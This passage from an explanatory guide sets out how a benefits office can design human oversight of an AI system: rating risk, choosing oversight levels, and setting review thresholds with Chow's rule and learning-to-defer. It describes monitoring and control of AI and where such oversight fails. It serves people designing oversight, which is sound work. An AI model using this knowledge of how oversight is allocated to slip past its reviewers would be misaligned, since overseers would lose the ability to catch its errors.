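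A second reason is the right to be heard. People affected by a decision should be able to learn about it, give their side and challenge it, which requires someone who can listen and reconsider. Green cites concerns that automated systems often deny people these opportunities. Accountability is a related reason, because a claimant or court can ask an official to justify a decision and hold them responsible for it. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. It notes that the EU's highest court has also linked fairness to human intervention.

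These reasons do not justify having a reviewer who only clicks "approve". A claimant gains nothing from a hearing with someone who cannot change the result, and it makes little sense to hold accountable an official who could not have known better. Green points out that review after a complaint helps only people who know they can complain and are able to do so, and by then the harm may already have happened. The benefits office therefore needs a caseworker to hear the household's side before it suspends payments.

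### What reviewers need

Time is the easiest requirement to check. If reviewing a payslip properly takes three minutes (an invented figure), reviewing all 800 would take 40 staff hours a day, twice what the office has. The office could give each payslip 90 seconds, but that would leave no time for suspensions, and caseworkers would have to skip something on every payslip. It would do better to review fewer cases properly.

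Reviewers also need information from outside the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that people can monitor a system only if they detect the relevant cues, and that a poor interface or too little viewing time can prevent this. For a suspension, the cues would include the two documents that supposedly conflict, the household's recent letters and a phone number.

Competent overseers understand both the work and the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. The office needs subject experts to review individual cases and people trained to detect AI failures to look for patterns across many cases. It also has to maintain these skills, because people who only check a machine's work can lose the ability to do it themselves. For example, caseworkers could calculate some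 awards without the system each week.

A reviewer has authority if they can reject an output without asking permission or being penalized for it. The Polish software is an example to avoid, because it asked clerks for an explanation only when they disagreed with it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green suggests that researchers evaluate whether this helps. The requirement might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes accepting a wrong output easier than rejecting it. The office could ask for a one-line reason for every suspension, whether the caseworker confirms or rejects it.

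Finally, reviewers need to be independent of the system's suggestion and free from pressure to agree with it. For new claims, the caseworker could type in the income from the payslip before the system shows its own figure, and the software could flag any difference. This loses most of the time the system was meant to save, so the office might do it only for agency workers, whose payslips the system misreads most often. Pressure from managers is harder to remove through design. If caseworkers have a target for the number of suspensions they clear in an hour, each one they question makes the target harder to meet.

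## Rating the risk and setting the level of oversight

The benefits office has 20 hours a day for checking the system's work, and hurried checks miss errors. Part of that time must go to suspensions and new claims, which the law requires it to check. To divide the rest, the office has to rate the risk in each function and choose a level of oversight to match. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also ties oversight to risk in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026). It asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

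### What to rate

Six factors matter for most functions.

- **Severity** is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone if nobody corrected it. The office should rate the worst credible result as well as the usual one. An email that reveals a claimant's address is usually an embarrassment, but it could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.
- **Likelihood** is the share of the function's outputs that are wrong. It has to come from a test of that function, because the system misreads 3% of payslips but gets nearly one reduction in five wrong.
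- **The number of people affected** includes everyone a single fault could reach before somebody stopped it. A suspension affects one household, but in the office's outage test the system proposed 400 in one evening.
- **Reversibility** is whether the office can put the person back where they were, which takes more than correcting the record.
- **Speed** is the time between the output and its effect. The office should compare it with the time a caseworker needs for a proper check.
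- **Noticeability** is whether anyone would notice an error that slipped through, and how soon. A household whose payment stops will ring the office. A person whom the chat window wrongly tells not to bother applying may never find out.

For AI agents, IMDA also lists the agent's autonomy and the scope of its actions. Both affect the factors above, since an agent with more tools can reach more people, and one that makes its own plans can go wrong in more ways.

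Words like "high" and "serious" mean different things to different people, so the office describes each score before anyone uses it. Its scale runs from 1 to 4 and, like its other figures, is invented.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Inconvenience | Small loss of money or time | Loss of rent money or of access to a benefit | Danger to someone's home, health or safety |
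| Likelihood | Under 1% of outputs | 1–5% | Over 5%, up to 10% | Over 10% |
| People one fault could reach in a day | Up to 10 | 11–100 | 101–1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Reversibility | Fully, at once | Fully, but the person goes short meanwhile | Partly | Not at all |
| Speed | More than a month | Days or weeks | Hours | Minutes or less |
| Noticeability | The person affected notices at once | Someone notices within weeks | Only a check would reveal it | Probably nobody notices |

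Two people should score each function separately and then compare. If a caseworker gives a late rent payment a 2 and a debt adviser gives it a 4, the office can learn something about rent arrears from the disagreement, which an average of 3 would hide. If nobody knows what score to give, the office should enter the highest one until a test justifies a lower one.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government ties a risk score to a required level of human involvement. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it must complete a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about consultation and safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for consultation and safeguards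 may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final percentage puts the project at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Typical impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | As for Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
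| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III |

The descriptions of impact and human involvement come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and updated the questionnaire to match. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a consultation draft from November 2024, kept the division between the lower and upper levels but described the human role in more detail. People would help with quality assurance and could override the system at the lower levels, and would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the upper levels.

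The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. Adding that step therefore does not exempt a department from the assessment.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The model scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I, so the directive didn't require direct human involvement in its decisions.

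Canada's scheme has the advantage that a department can't finish the assessment and then ignore it. But its four levels of impact lead to only two levels of human involvement, with nothing in between for a function whose cases differ widely in risk. It also gives a whole project a single level, so if the benefits office scored its system this way, payslip reading and suspensions would get the same level.

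### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) uses a much simpler scheme. An organisation rates the probability that a decision will harm someone and the severity of that harm, each as low or high. The resulting four-cell matrix helps the organisation choose whether to have a human in the loop, over the loop (roughly what others call "on the loop") or out of the loop. An online shop's product recommendations rate low on both, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop.

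The matrix is less helpful when one rating is high and the other low, as with a rare but devastating error. The framework therefore adds other factors: the type of harm, whether it can be reversed, and whether it is feasible to involve a person. For example, nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading. Under the framework, a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or the system should shut down safely if that isn't possible.

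The 2020 edition covers AI in general, and Singapore has since added a framework for AI agents. In it, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to choose significant checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This makes reversibility more prominent than it was in the matrix.

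### Influence and consequence

Engineers who simulate medical devices on computers rate a different pair of factors, model influence and decision consequence. ASME V&V 40, a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, defines a model's risk as a combination of the two. Model influence is how much the model contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong.

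The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same two factors to AI in its January 2025 draft guidance on evidence about drugs. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose and which stay under observation. The model's influence is therefore high, and a mistake could kill someone. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could also harm a patient, but the model has less influence because the manufacturer independently measures a sample before releasing the vials.

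Model influence is useful for rating functions that only advise. On new claims, the system's figure is one of several pieces of evidence when the caseworker reads the payslip, but it has far more influence when the queue is long and the caseworker skips it. The office should therefore base its rating of influence on what staff actually do.

Under the FDA's draft, a company needs stronger evidence that its model works when the risk is higher, but the risk rating doesn't determine how closely a person should watch the model. The benefits office can still apply the idea to a function with high influence and serious consequences. It can demand better proof that the system is reliable, or reduce the system's influence by giving a person independent information and the time to use it.

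### Types and levels of automation

The three schemes above rate a decision or a system as a whole. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines such as aircraft, instead divided the task into four types of work. These are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Designers can automate each type to a different degree.

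They rated the degree of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at level 10 it makes every decision without their input.

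Suspending a payment involves all four types of work. The system can collect the documents and compare their dates and names with little human involvement, because a caseworker can repeat the comparison. The decision to suspend needs a caseworker, since it may depend on why the documents are missing. The software can then carry out the suspension by itself. An office that oversaw all four steps equally would spend too much time on the documents or too little on the decision.

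Parasuraman and his colleagues also proposed that designers first evaluate how a design would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjust the level if necessary. The model doesn't calculate the right level. It is useful to the benefits office mainly because it treats the reviewer's performance as part of the risk, which a score for impact and likelihood leaves out.

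### Problems with matrices and total scores

A risk matrix gives many different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared matrix ratings with a simple numerical measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

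Cox showed that the ratings can even be "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones common. To see why, take a two-by-two matrix in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard with two low ratings is a low risk, and one with a high and a low rating is a medium risk. Now suppose that the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, so that the more severe ones are less likely:

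| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating and the largest risk. Every hazard on that line that the matrix rates "low" has a larger risk than every hazard it rates "medium", so an organisation that dealt with the hazards rated "medium" first would do worse than one that picked at random. In many workplaces, severe errors are indeed rarer than mild ones.

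Cox recommended that organisations use matrices with caution and clearly explain the judgements behind each rating. He also worked out conditions that a matrix has to meet to avoid the worst mistakes. One is that every risk in its top category should be larger than every risk in its bottom category.

His yardstick multiplies probability by severity, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros as equal to a certain loss of 100 euros. A family may reasonably disagree if losing the 10,000 euros would mean losing its home. Some harms are also hard to measure. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or invasion of privacy, and that weighing them against a system's benefits takes political and ethical judgement. For example, the benefits office can't calculate how many wrong reductions are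 as bad as one eviction, even though it can measure how many reductions are wrong.

Another problem with adding up scores is that low scores on some factors can cancel out a very high one. The next table shows the office's scores. Function 2 covers only the 750 daily payslips from households that already receive the benefit, and in tests, functions 1, 4 and 5 had error rates between 1% and 5%.

| Function | Severity | Likelihood | People | Reversibility | Speed | Noticeability | Total |
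|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers general questions | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2. Reads income from payslips | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 3. Lowers an award | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 4. Suspends payment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| 5. Reads email, opens the case file and replies | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

Suspending payment has the lowest total of the five, although it can leave a family homeless. It scores low because it affects few households a day, at least while a daily limit is in force, and because those households notice at once, but neither fact helps a family whose rent is due tomorrow. Slightly different scores would change the order, but the oversight of an office's most serious decision shouldn't depend on whether somebody entered a 1 or a 2 for noticeability.

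The same objection applies to Canada's questionnaire. The 20 questions about impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and reversibility, are worth 52 of the 169 points, while the questions about data are worth 55. A project with the maximum score for impact and no other points would reach 31%, or Level II, where the system may decide alone. It would need at least 35 more points to reach Level III. In practice it would probably get some of those points, since it would also score for the type of decision and the people it serves.

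The deduction for safeguards can also lower a project's level. A project with 99 risk points scores about 59%, which is Level III, but deducting 15% of that score brings it just under 50%, which is Level II. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but here the deduction could remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has investigated less may receive a lower score.

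Organisations can prevent this with overriding conditions, which set a minimum level of oversight whatever the total score. Car manufacturers used to multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, which could rank a potentially fatal fault (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a moderate one (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). A handbook that US and German industry bodies issued in 2019 replaced this multiplication with a table that puts severity first. The benefits office could similarly decide that no function with a severity of 4 may act alone while it can still cause that harm. It would then use total scores only to divide the remaining time among less serious functions.

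### Five levels of oversight

The office also needs a set of oversight levels to choose from, more precise than in, on or out of the loop. The table lists five, from most to least human involvement. It roughly matches them to the scale that Parasuraman and his colleagues used, and to the roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang.

| Oversight level | How it works | If nobody responds | Ten-point scale | Role in Feng, McDonald and Zhang |
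|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | The system supplies information or a suggestion, and a person makes the decision | There is no decision | 2–4 | Operator or collaborator |
| Prior approval | An output or action takes effect only after a person has accepted it | The output waits | 5 | No exact match |
| Selected-case approval | The system acts alone except in cases that meet a stated condition, which a person must approve | Selected cases wait; the rest take effect | 5 for selected cases, 7 or 8 for the rest | Approver |
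| Live monitoring | The system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene | The output takes effect | 6 or 7 | Observer |
| Sampled review | The system acts alone, and people check a sample of its work afterwards | The output takes effect | 8 | Observer, but after the event |

The third column is the quickest way to tell the levels apart. Software suppliers sometimes say a system has human approval when it gives staff an hour to object and then goes ahead. That is a veto, so the payment stops if the caseworker is at lunch, whereas under prior approval it would continue until somebody approved stopping it.

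When the AI advises, the person starts from the case and consults the system. Prior approval is faster because the person starts from a finished answer, but this invites automation bias. The office should prefer advice where a decision involves discretion or where reviewers have stopped reading what they approve.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead. An approver responds only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a step that needs consent. An observer can watch and press an emergency stop. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a choice that designers make, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still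 have an operator.

Their "approver" corresponds to selected-case approval, because the agent does most things without asking. Someone who read the word as prior approval would expect far more oversight than the role provides. IMDA, which cites their work, reduces the five roles to four levels. At the strictest, a person reviews and approves every action. The loosest combines watching with auditing afterwards. The benefits office should treat watching and auditing as separate levels, because only a person who is watching can still stop an action.

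The roles also describe a user and the agent that works for them. In a benefits office, the claimant has the most to lose but is neither the agent's user nor its overseer. An arrangement that suits the caseworker may therefore still provide too little oversight.

### Choosing a level

The office can choose a level by asking four questions about each function, in this order:

1. **Does the law fix the level?** If it does, the office adopts that level as a minimum and uses the other questions to see whether the function needs more.
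2. **Can the office undo the harm before anyone suffers from it?** If it can, or if the harm is trivial, sampled review is enough. If not, the office goes on to the next question.
3. **Can a person see the error in a single case?** The reviewer must be able to do so with the documents and time the office will really provide. If they can't, approval adds only a signature, and the office has to supply the missing information or change the function.
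4. **Is there time to intervene?** There is if the effect comes later or if the system can wait. The office then chooses prior approval, or selected-case approval if it can identify the cases that need a person. If the action can't wait but somebody could halt the system before much harm was done, live monitoring may be enough.

The office should restrict or withhold a function if a person could neither see nor stop a serious error. To restrict it, the office might remove a permission, limit amounts or allow only standard wording, then ask the questions again about what is left. On Teichmann's similar reading of the AI Act, nobody should deploy a high-risk system if its provider can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, even with state-of-the-art measures.

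A single "no" rules out a level, however well a function scores elsewhere. For example, if a function would harm people irreversibly and reviewers can't see its errors, it is unsuitable for prior approval even if it handles only ten cases a day.

Live monitoring will suit fewer functions than its popularity suggests. It works when a problem is visible from outside and builds slowly enough for someone to react, as when an overseer sees the number of proposed suspensions climb from ten to fifty. It is a poor way to catch individual misreadings, because the overseer would have to read each payslip as fast as the software does, and people who watch for rare events miss many of them.

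The four questions deliberately leave out likelihood. An office usually has too few cases to estimate the chance of a rare and terrible error, and an optimistic guess could justify leaving the system without oversight. One objection is that almost any function could cause a disaster in some imaginable chain of events, so an anxious office would require approval for everything. To avoid this, the office should consider only harms that its inventory, its tests or experience elsewhere make credible. It can then use likelihood to decide how many cases to sample and how broadly to define the condition for selected-case approval.

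### Levels for the benefits office

The table shows the result for each function. Payslip reading has two rows because the law treats new claims differently.

| Function | What decides the level | Oversight level | Restrictions and other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers general questions | Nobody can undo the harm or step in before the person reads the answer | Sampled review, once restricted | General information only; no answer tells people that they don't qualify |
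| 2. Reads income, new claims (50 a day) | The law requires meaningful human involvement | Person decides with AI advice | Payslip beside the suggested figure |
| 2. Reads income, existing households (750 a day) | The office can correct a figure before it affects a payment | Sampled review | Extra checks for agency workers |
| 3. Lowers an award | The household would go short, but a caseworker can see the error and has time to stop it | Selected-case approval | Notice to the household; review of any reduction it objects to |
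| 4. Suspends payment | The law requires a caseworker's decision, and the harm may be permanent | Prior approval | Payment continues until a caseworker decides; daily limit |
| 5. Reads email, opens the case file and replies | Nobody can undo a disclosure, and replies go out immediately | Selected-case approval, once restricted | Access only to the verified sender's file; no decisions on entitlement |

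The level of oversight is hardest to set for lowering an award. Back payment eventually makes up for a wrong reduction, but the household still has to pay this month's rent, so sampled review is too weak. A caseworker with the payslip and the bonus rules can see the error, and there are usually days or weeks before the next payment. The choice is therefore between prior approval for all 60 reductions a day and selected-case approval for some of them.

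With about 11 of the 60 wrong, having a caseworker approve each one is a serious option. Suppose each approval takes ten minutes, because the caseworker may have to look at earlier months or ring an employer. All 60 would take ten hours. Suspensions take another five hours at 30 minutes each, including a call to the household, and the payslips for new claims take two and a half hours at three minutes each. That would leave only two and a half hours a day for objections, emails and every sampled check. (These times are invented.)

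The reductions also differ in risk. A cut of four euros for someone with one employer and a clear payslip is less likely to be wrong than a cut of 200 euros for an agency worker, and an error would do less damage. If the office can reliably tell such cases apart, it can send perhaps half the reductions to a caseworker and save five hours. Until it has tested a way of doing so, it should send all 60 to a caseworker and postpone something less urgent, such as the automatic email replies.

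The office handles suspensions the same way whatever its workload. If no caseworker reviews the case before the payment run, the household is paid, and the office accepts the risk of having to reclaim the money. The office can bear that risk more easily than the household can bear a missed rent payment.

Having caseworkers approve reductions will catch only some of the misread payslips. When the system reads an income as higher than it is, it may propose a reduction, which a caseworker then examines. When it reads an income as lower than it is, it proposes nothing, and the household may receive too much for months and later have to repay it. Sampled review of the 750 payslips is the office's main chance to find those errors. The sample should include extra payslips from agency workers.

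The office can rely on sampled review for the chat window only because it first restricts what the system says. An employee who knows the rules could spot a wrong answer, but the visitor will have read it within seconds, and holding every answer for approval would leave no reason to have the chat window. The most serious error is telling someone entitled to the benefit not to apply. The office therefore has the system describe the general rules and invite everyone who asks about their own case to submit a claim, which a caseworker will decide. Some people will spend an hour applying in vain, and the office will have some extra work. The system can still give wrong answers about opening hours or required forms, but reviewing a weekly sample is enough for those.

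The office also needs to restrict the email agent first, because staff have no time to approve every reply. Once the agent can open only the verified sender's file, it can send routine replies without approval, such as confirming that a document has arrived. Replies that discuss someone's circumstances should wait for a caseworker.

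## Choosing which individual cases a person reviews

The benefits office put two functions under selected-case approval, so it needs a condition for each that determines which cases wait for a caseworker. The email agent's replies are sorted by content, and any reply that discusses someone's circumstances waits. Reductions all affect a household in the same way, so the office has to sort them by how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. A reduction goes to a caseworker if its estimated chance of error is above the review threshold.

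Calculating the threshold from the costs of reviewing and not reviewing a case is better than picking a round number such as 5%, because the office then has to state what it assumes about both costs.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed, on models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong and can leave the case to a human expert.

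Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.2 for handing the case to a person. A classifier that is 90% sure should answer, because its average penalty would be 0.1, but one that is 70% sure should hand the case over, because answering would raise the average penalty to 0.3. The break-even point is 80%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows using the same 0.2 penalty.

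The rule also works in euros. If reviewing a reduction costs €8 and an uncorrected error costs €400 (both figures are invented), the office should review any reduction with more than a 2% chance of error (8 ÷ 400).

This assumes that €8 is the full cost of handing over a case, which would be true if caseworkers never made mistakes. In practice, they miss errors and sometimes change correct outputs, so the office needs a formula that accounts for both.

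### A threshold for imperfect reviewers

The formula uses six quantities. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for lowering an award |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the reduction is wrong | Differs from case to case |
| L | Loss if nobody corrects a wrong reduction | €400 |
| c | Cost of one review | €8 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.7 |
| f | Share of correct reductions that the caseworker wrongly changes | 0.02 |
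| M | Loss from wrongly changing a correct reduction | €100 |

The €8 pays for 12 minutes of a caseworker's time, ten for the check and two to record the result. Besides the missing money, which the office eventually pays back, L includes late-rent charges, the hardship of a month on too little money and the work of correcting the award. M is smaller because the household receives too much for a while and then has to repay it.

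If nobody reviews the reduction, the expected loss is p·L. If a caseworker reviews it, the office pays for the review, some errors still get through and some correct reductions become wrong. The expected cost is then:

c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M

Review pays when this is less than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what it costs in staff time and new mistakes. The threshold p* is the chance of error at which the two sides are equal:

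p* = (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M)

For reductions, this gives (8 + 2) ÷ (280 + 2), or about 3.5%. With perfect reviewers (d = 1 and f = 0), the formula becomes Chow's rule and gives 2% again.

If caseworkers catch only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%. A reduction with a 5% chance of error would then go ahead without review, although an error could harm the household just as much as before. By the formula, such a weak review isn't worth €8 in that case, but the office shouldn't conclude that the case is safe. It should find out why caseworkers miss so many errors, and restrict the function if they can't do better.

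For suspensions, if the loss is €4,000 and the other values stay the same, the threshold is 0.36%. A suspension takes 30 minutes to review, so the review costs closer to €20, which raises the threshold to only about 0.8%. The system's suspensions are wrong more often than this, so nearly every one would go to a caseworker, which the law requires anyway.

The office can also use different values for different reductions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of rejection that varies by case, and the losses can vary too. For a reduction of €4, L might be €40 and M €10, which puts the threshold at 29%. For a reduction that takes most of a family's rent money, the threshold would be far below 3.5%.

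The office should estimate the cost of a review by timing its own staff, because published figures can be hard to interpret. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide that quotes prices from July 2026 and doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated the percentage. The figure excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. Most of the remaining variable cost is for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Tokens can be very cheap, so oversight can make up a large share of the variable costs without costing much per case.

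### Estimating the chance of error

The formula needs a value of p for each reduction. The payslip reader's confidence figure is a poor choice because it refers only to the reading of the payslip, and a reduction is much more likely to be wrong than a payslip reading.

The office's test results show that it can't let a reduction skip review just because the payslip reader was confident. About 600 of the 750 daily payslips from existing households carry a confidence figure of 99%, and the system misreads 2% of those, or 12. If half of the 12 readings are too high, they cause six wrong reductions. If correct reductions are spread evenly, about 39 would also come from these 600 payslips. Six of 45 reductions would then be wrong, or 13%, far above the threshold.

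It therefore adds outside checks, such as comparing the income with previous months. Suppose a new test shows that the checks find no disagreement in 30 of the 60 daily reductions, and that 2% of those are wrong. In the other 30, the checks find a disagreement, and 35% are wrong. Only this second group's error rate exceeds the threshold, and reviewing the group takes six hours a day instead of the 12 needed for all 60.

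At a detection rate of 0.7, caseworkers would catch about seven of the 11 wrong reductions a day by reviewing that half. Reviewing the other 30 cases would take another six hours and catch one more error every two or three days. If the office doesn't review them, it will miss errors affecting about 100 households a year that caseworkers would have caught, so it should record that it has accepted this and why.

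These estimates don't have to be exact. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. For example, a caseworker reviews a reduction whether the chance of error is 20% or 40%.

An estimate on the wrong side of the threshold is a more serious problem. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites researchers who found that the rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of outcome. The benefits office has a similar problem with agency workers, because the system can report high confidence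 in its reading of their payslips and still misread one in ten. The office should estimate the chance of error for these payslips separately.

Some cases should go to a caseworker whatever the estimate. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, from novelty, where a case is very different from anything in the training data. A confidence figure can be badly wrong for a novel case because the model hasn't learned from anything similar. A separate filter can catch such cases before the model makes a prediction. In the benefits office, the filter could send a caseworker any reduction based on an unfamiliar payslip layout.

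### When there are more cases than hours

The threshold identifies the cases worth reviewing, but there may be too many for the available staff. For example, a larger agency might handle 10,000 reductions a month, of which 1,800 exceed the threshold. At an average of 12 minutes each, reviewing them would take 360 hours, but the agency has only 240 hours of staff time.

Cases should be ranked by how much loss an hour of review prevents, rather than by how likely they are to be wrong, because some of the cases most likely to be wrong may involve little money or take a long time to check. For one case, the loss prevented per hour is p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M, divided by the hours the review takes. The table uses invented figures, with the same d, f and M as before.

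| Kind of reduction | Cases | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Minutes per review | Hours needed | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency worker, large cut | 400 | 25% | €600 | 18 | 120 | €345 |
| Blurred payslip, medium cut | 600 | 10% | €400 | 6 | 60 | €262 |
| Several jobs, very large cut | 300 | 5% | €900 | 16 | 80 | €111 |
| Agency worker, small cut | 500 | 25% | €100 | 12 | 100 | €80 |

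The agency reviews all the cases in the top two rows, which takes 180 hours, and uses the other 60 hours for 225 of the 300 people with several jobs. This prevents losses of about €63,800. If it ranked cases only by their chance of error, it would spend 100 hours on small cuts to agency workers' awards and prevent about €54,600.

Another 120 hours of review would cost €4,800 at €40 an hour and prevent further losses of about €10,200, so the agency has a good case for more staff. Until it gets them, it can let the remaining 575 reductions take effect without review or keep paying the old awards until someone can review the cases. Keeping the old awards protects households from a sudden shortfall, but those whose reductions were correct will have more to repay.

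The selection rule can also include a limit on staff time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases the system leaves undecided below a set level. This keeps the reviewers' workload predictable, but the limit can be too low when the system makes unusually many mistakes.

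The period over which the agency counts its hours matters too. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer for each batch, such as a day, because work balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. Reductions can wait a few days if the next payment is still weeks away. Suspensions can't wait, because households would keep receiving payments that should have stopped. The benefits office should therefore reserve time for suspensions every day and use the remaining time for reductions.

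### Learning to defer

The threshold formula uses one detection rate for all reductions, but caseworkers are better at finding some errors than others. Suppose two reductions each have a 5% chance of being wrong. One depends on whether a payment was a bonus, and caseworkers catch 90% of such errors. The other depends on a photograph so blurred that they catch only 20%. Reviewing the first prevents an expected loss of €18, which is more than the review costs, while reviewing the second prevents only €4.

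Learning to defer trains a model to account for such differences. The model learns from past cases that include the human expert's decisions, and it hands a case to the expert when the expert is likely to do better. A model that relies only on its own uncertainty might hand over cases on which the expert is no better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, compared the two approaches and found that the model that had learned to defer adapted to the human decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses and achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

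*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a training method with a mathematical guarantee called consistency. Training a model directly to minimise the mistakes that it and the expert make together is hard, so the method minimises a more convenient substitute. Consistency means that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute leads to the best rule for when to defer to the expert.

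Real models are less flexible than this. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several early methods lack a further property, realizable H-consistency, which ensures that training finds a perfect rule whenever the developer's limited family of models contains one. Both properties describe what happens with unlimited data, so the benefits office can't use either to predict how many errors will get through next month.

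The method also assumes that future cases and reviewers will resemble those in the training data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) says that in most research the rule is learned once from past records, and proposes learning reviewers' abilities as they work instead. A reviewer's performance can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models performance as depending on how much work the person has already done, and sets lower and upper limits on that workload.

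The main obstacle for the benefits office is data. The office would need many reductions for which it knew the system's answer, a caseworker's independent answer and the correct answer. If caseworkers review only the cases the system selects, the office can't learn how well they would have done on the rest. The simpler threshold is a better starting point, perhaps with separate detection rates for a few common kinds of error.

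### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. It works with any model, including a poorly calibrated one.

Suppose the office wants a range for the income on each payslip. It measures how far the system's figure was from the true one on each of the 1,000 test payslips and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 99% range, it multiplies 1,001 by 0.99, rounds up and takes the 991st error. If that error is €180 (an invented figure), the true income on a new payslip will be within €180 of the system's figure with a probability of at least 99%.

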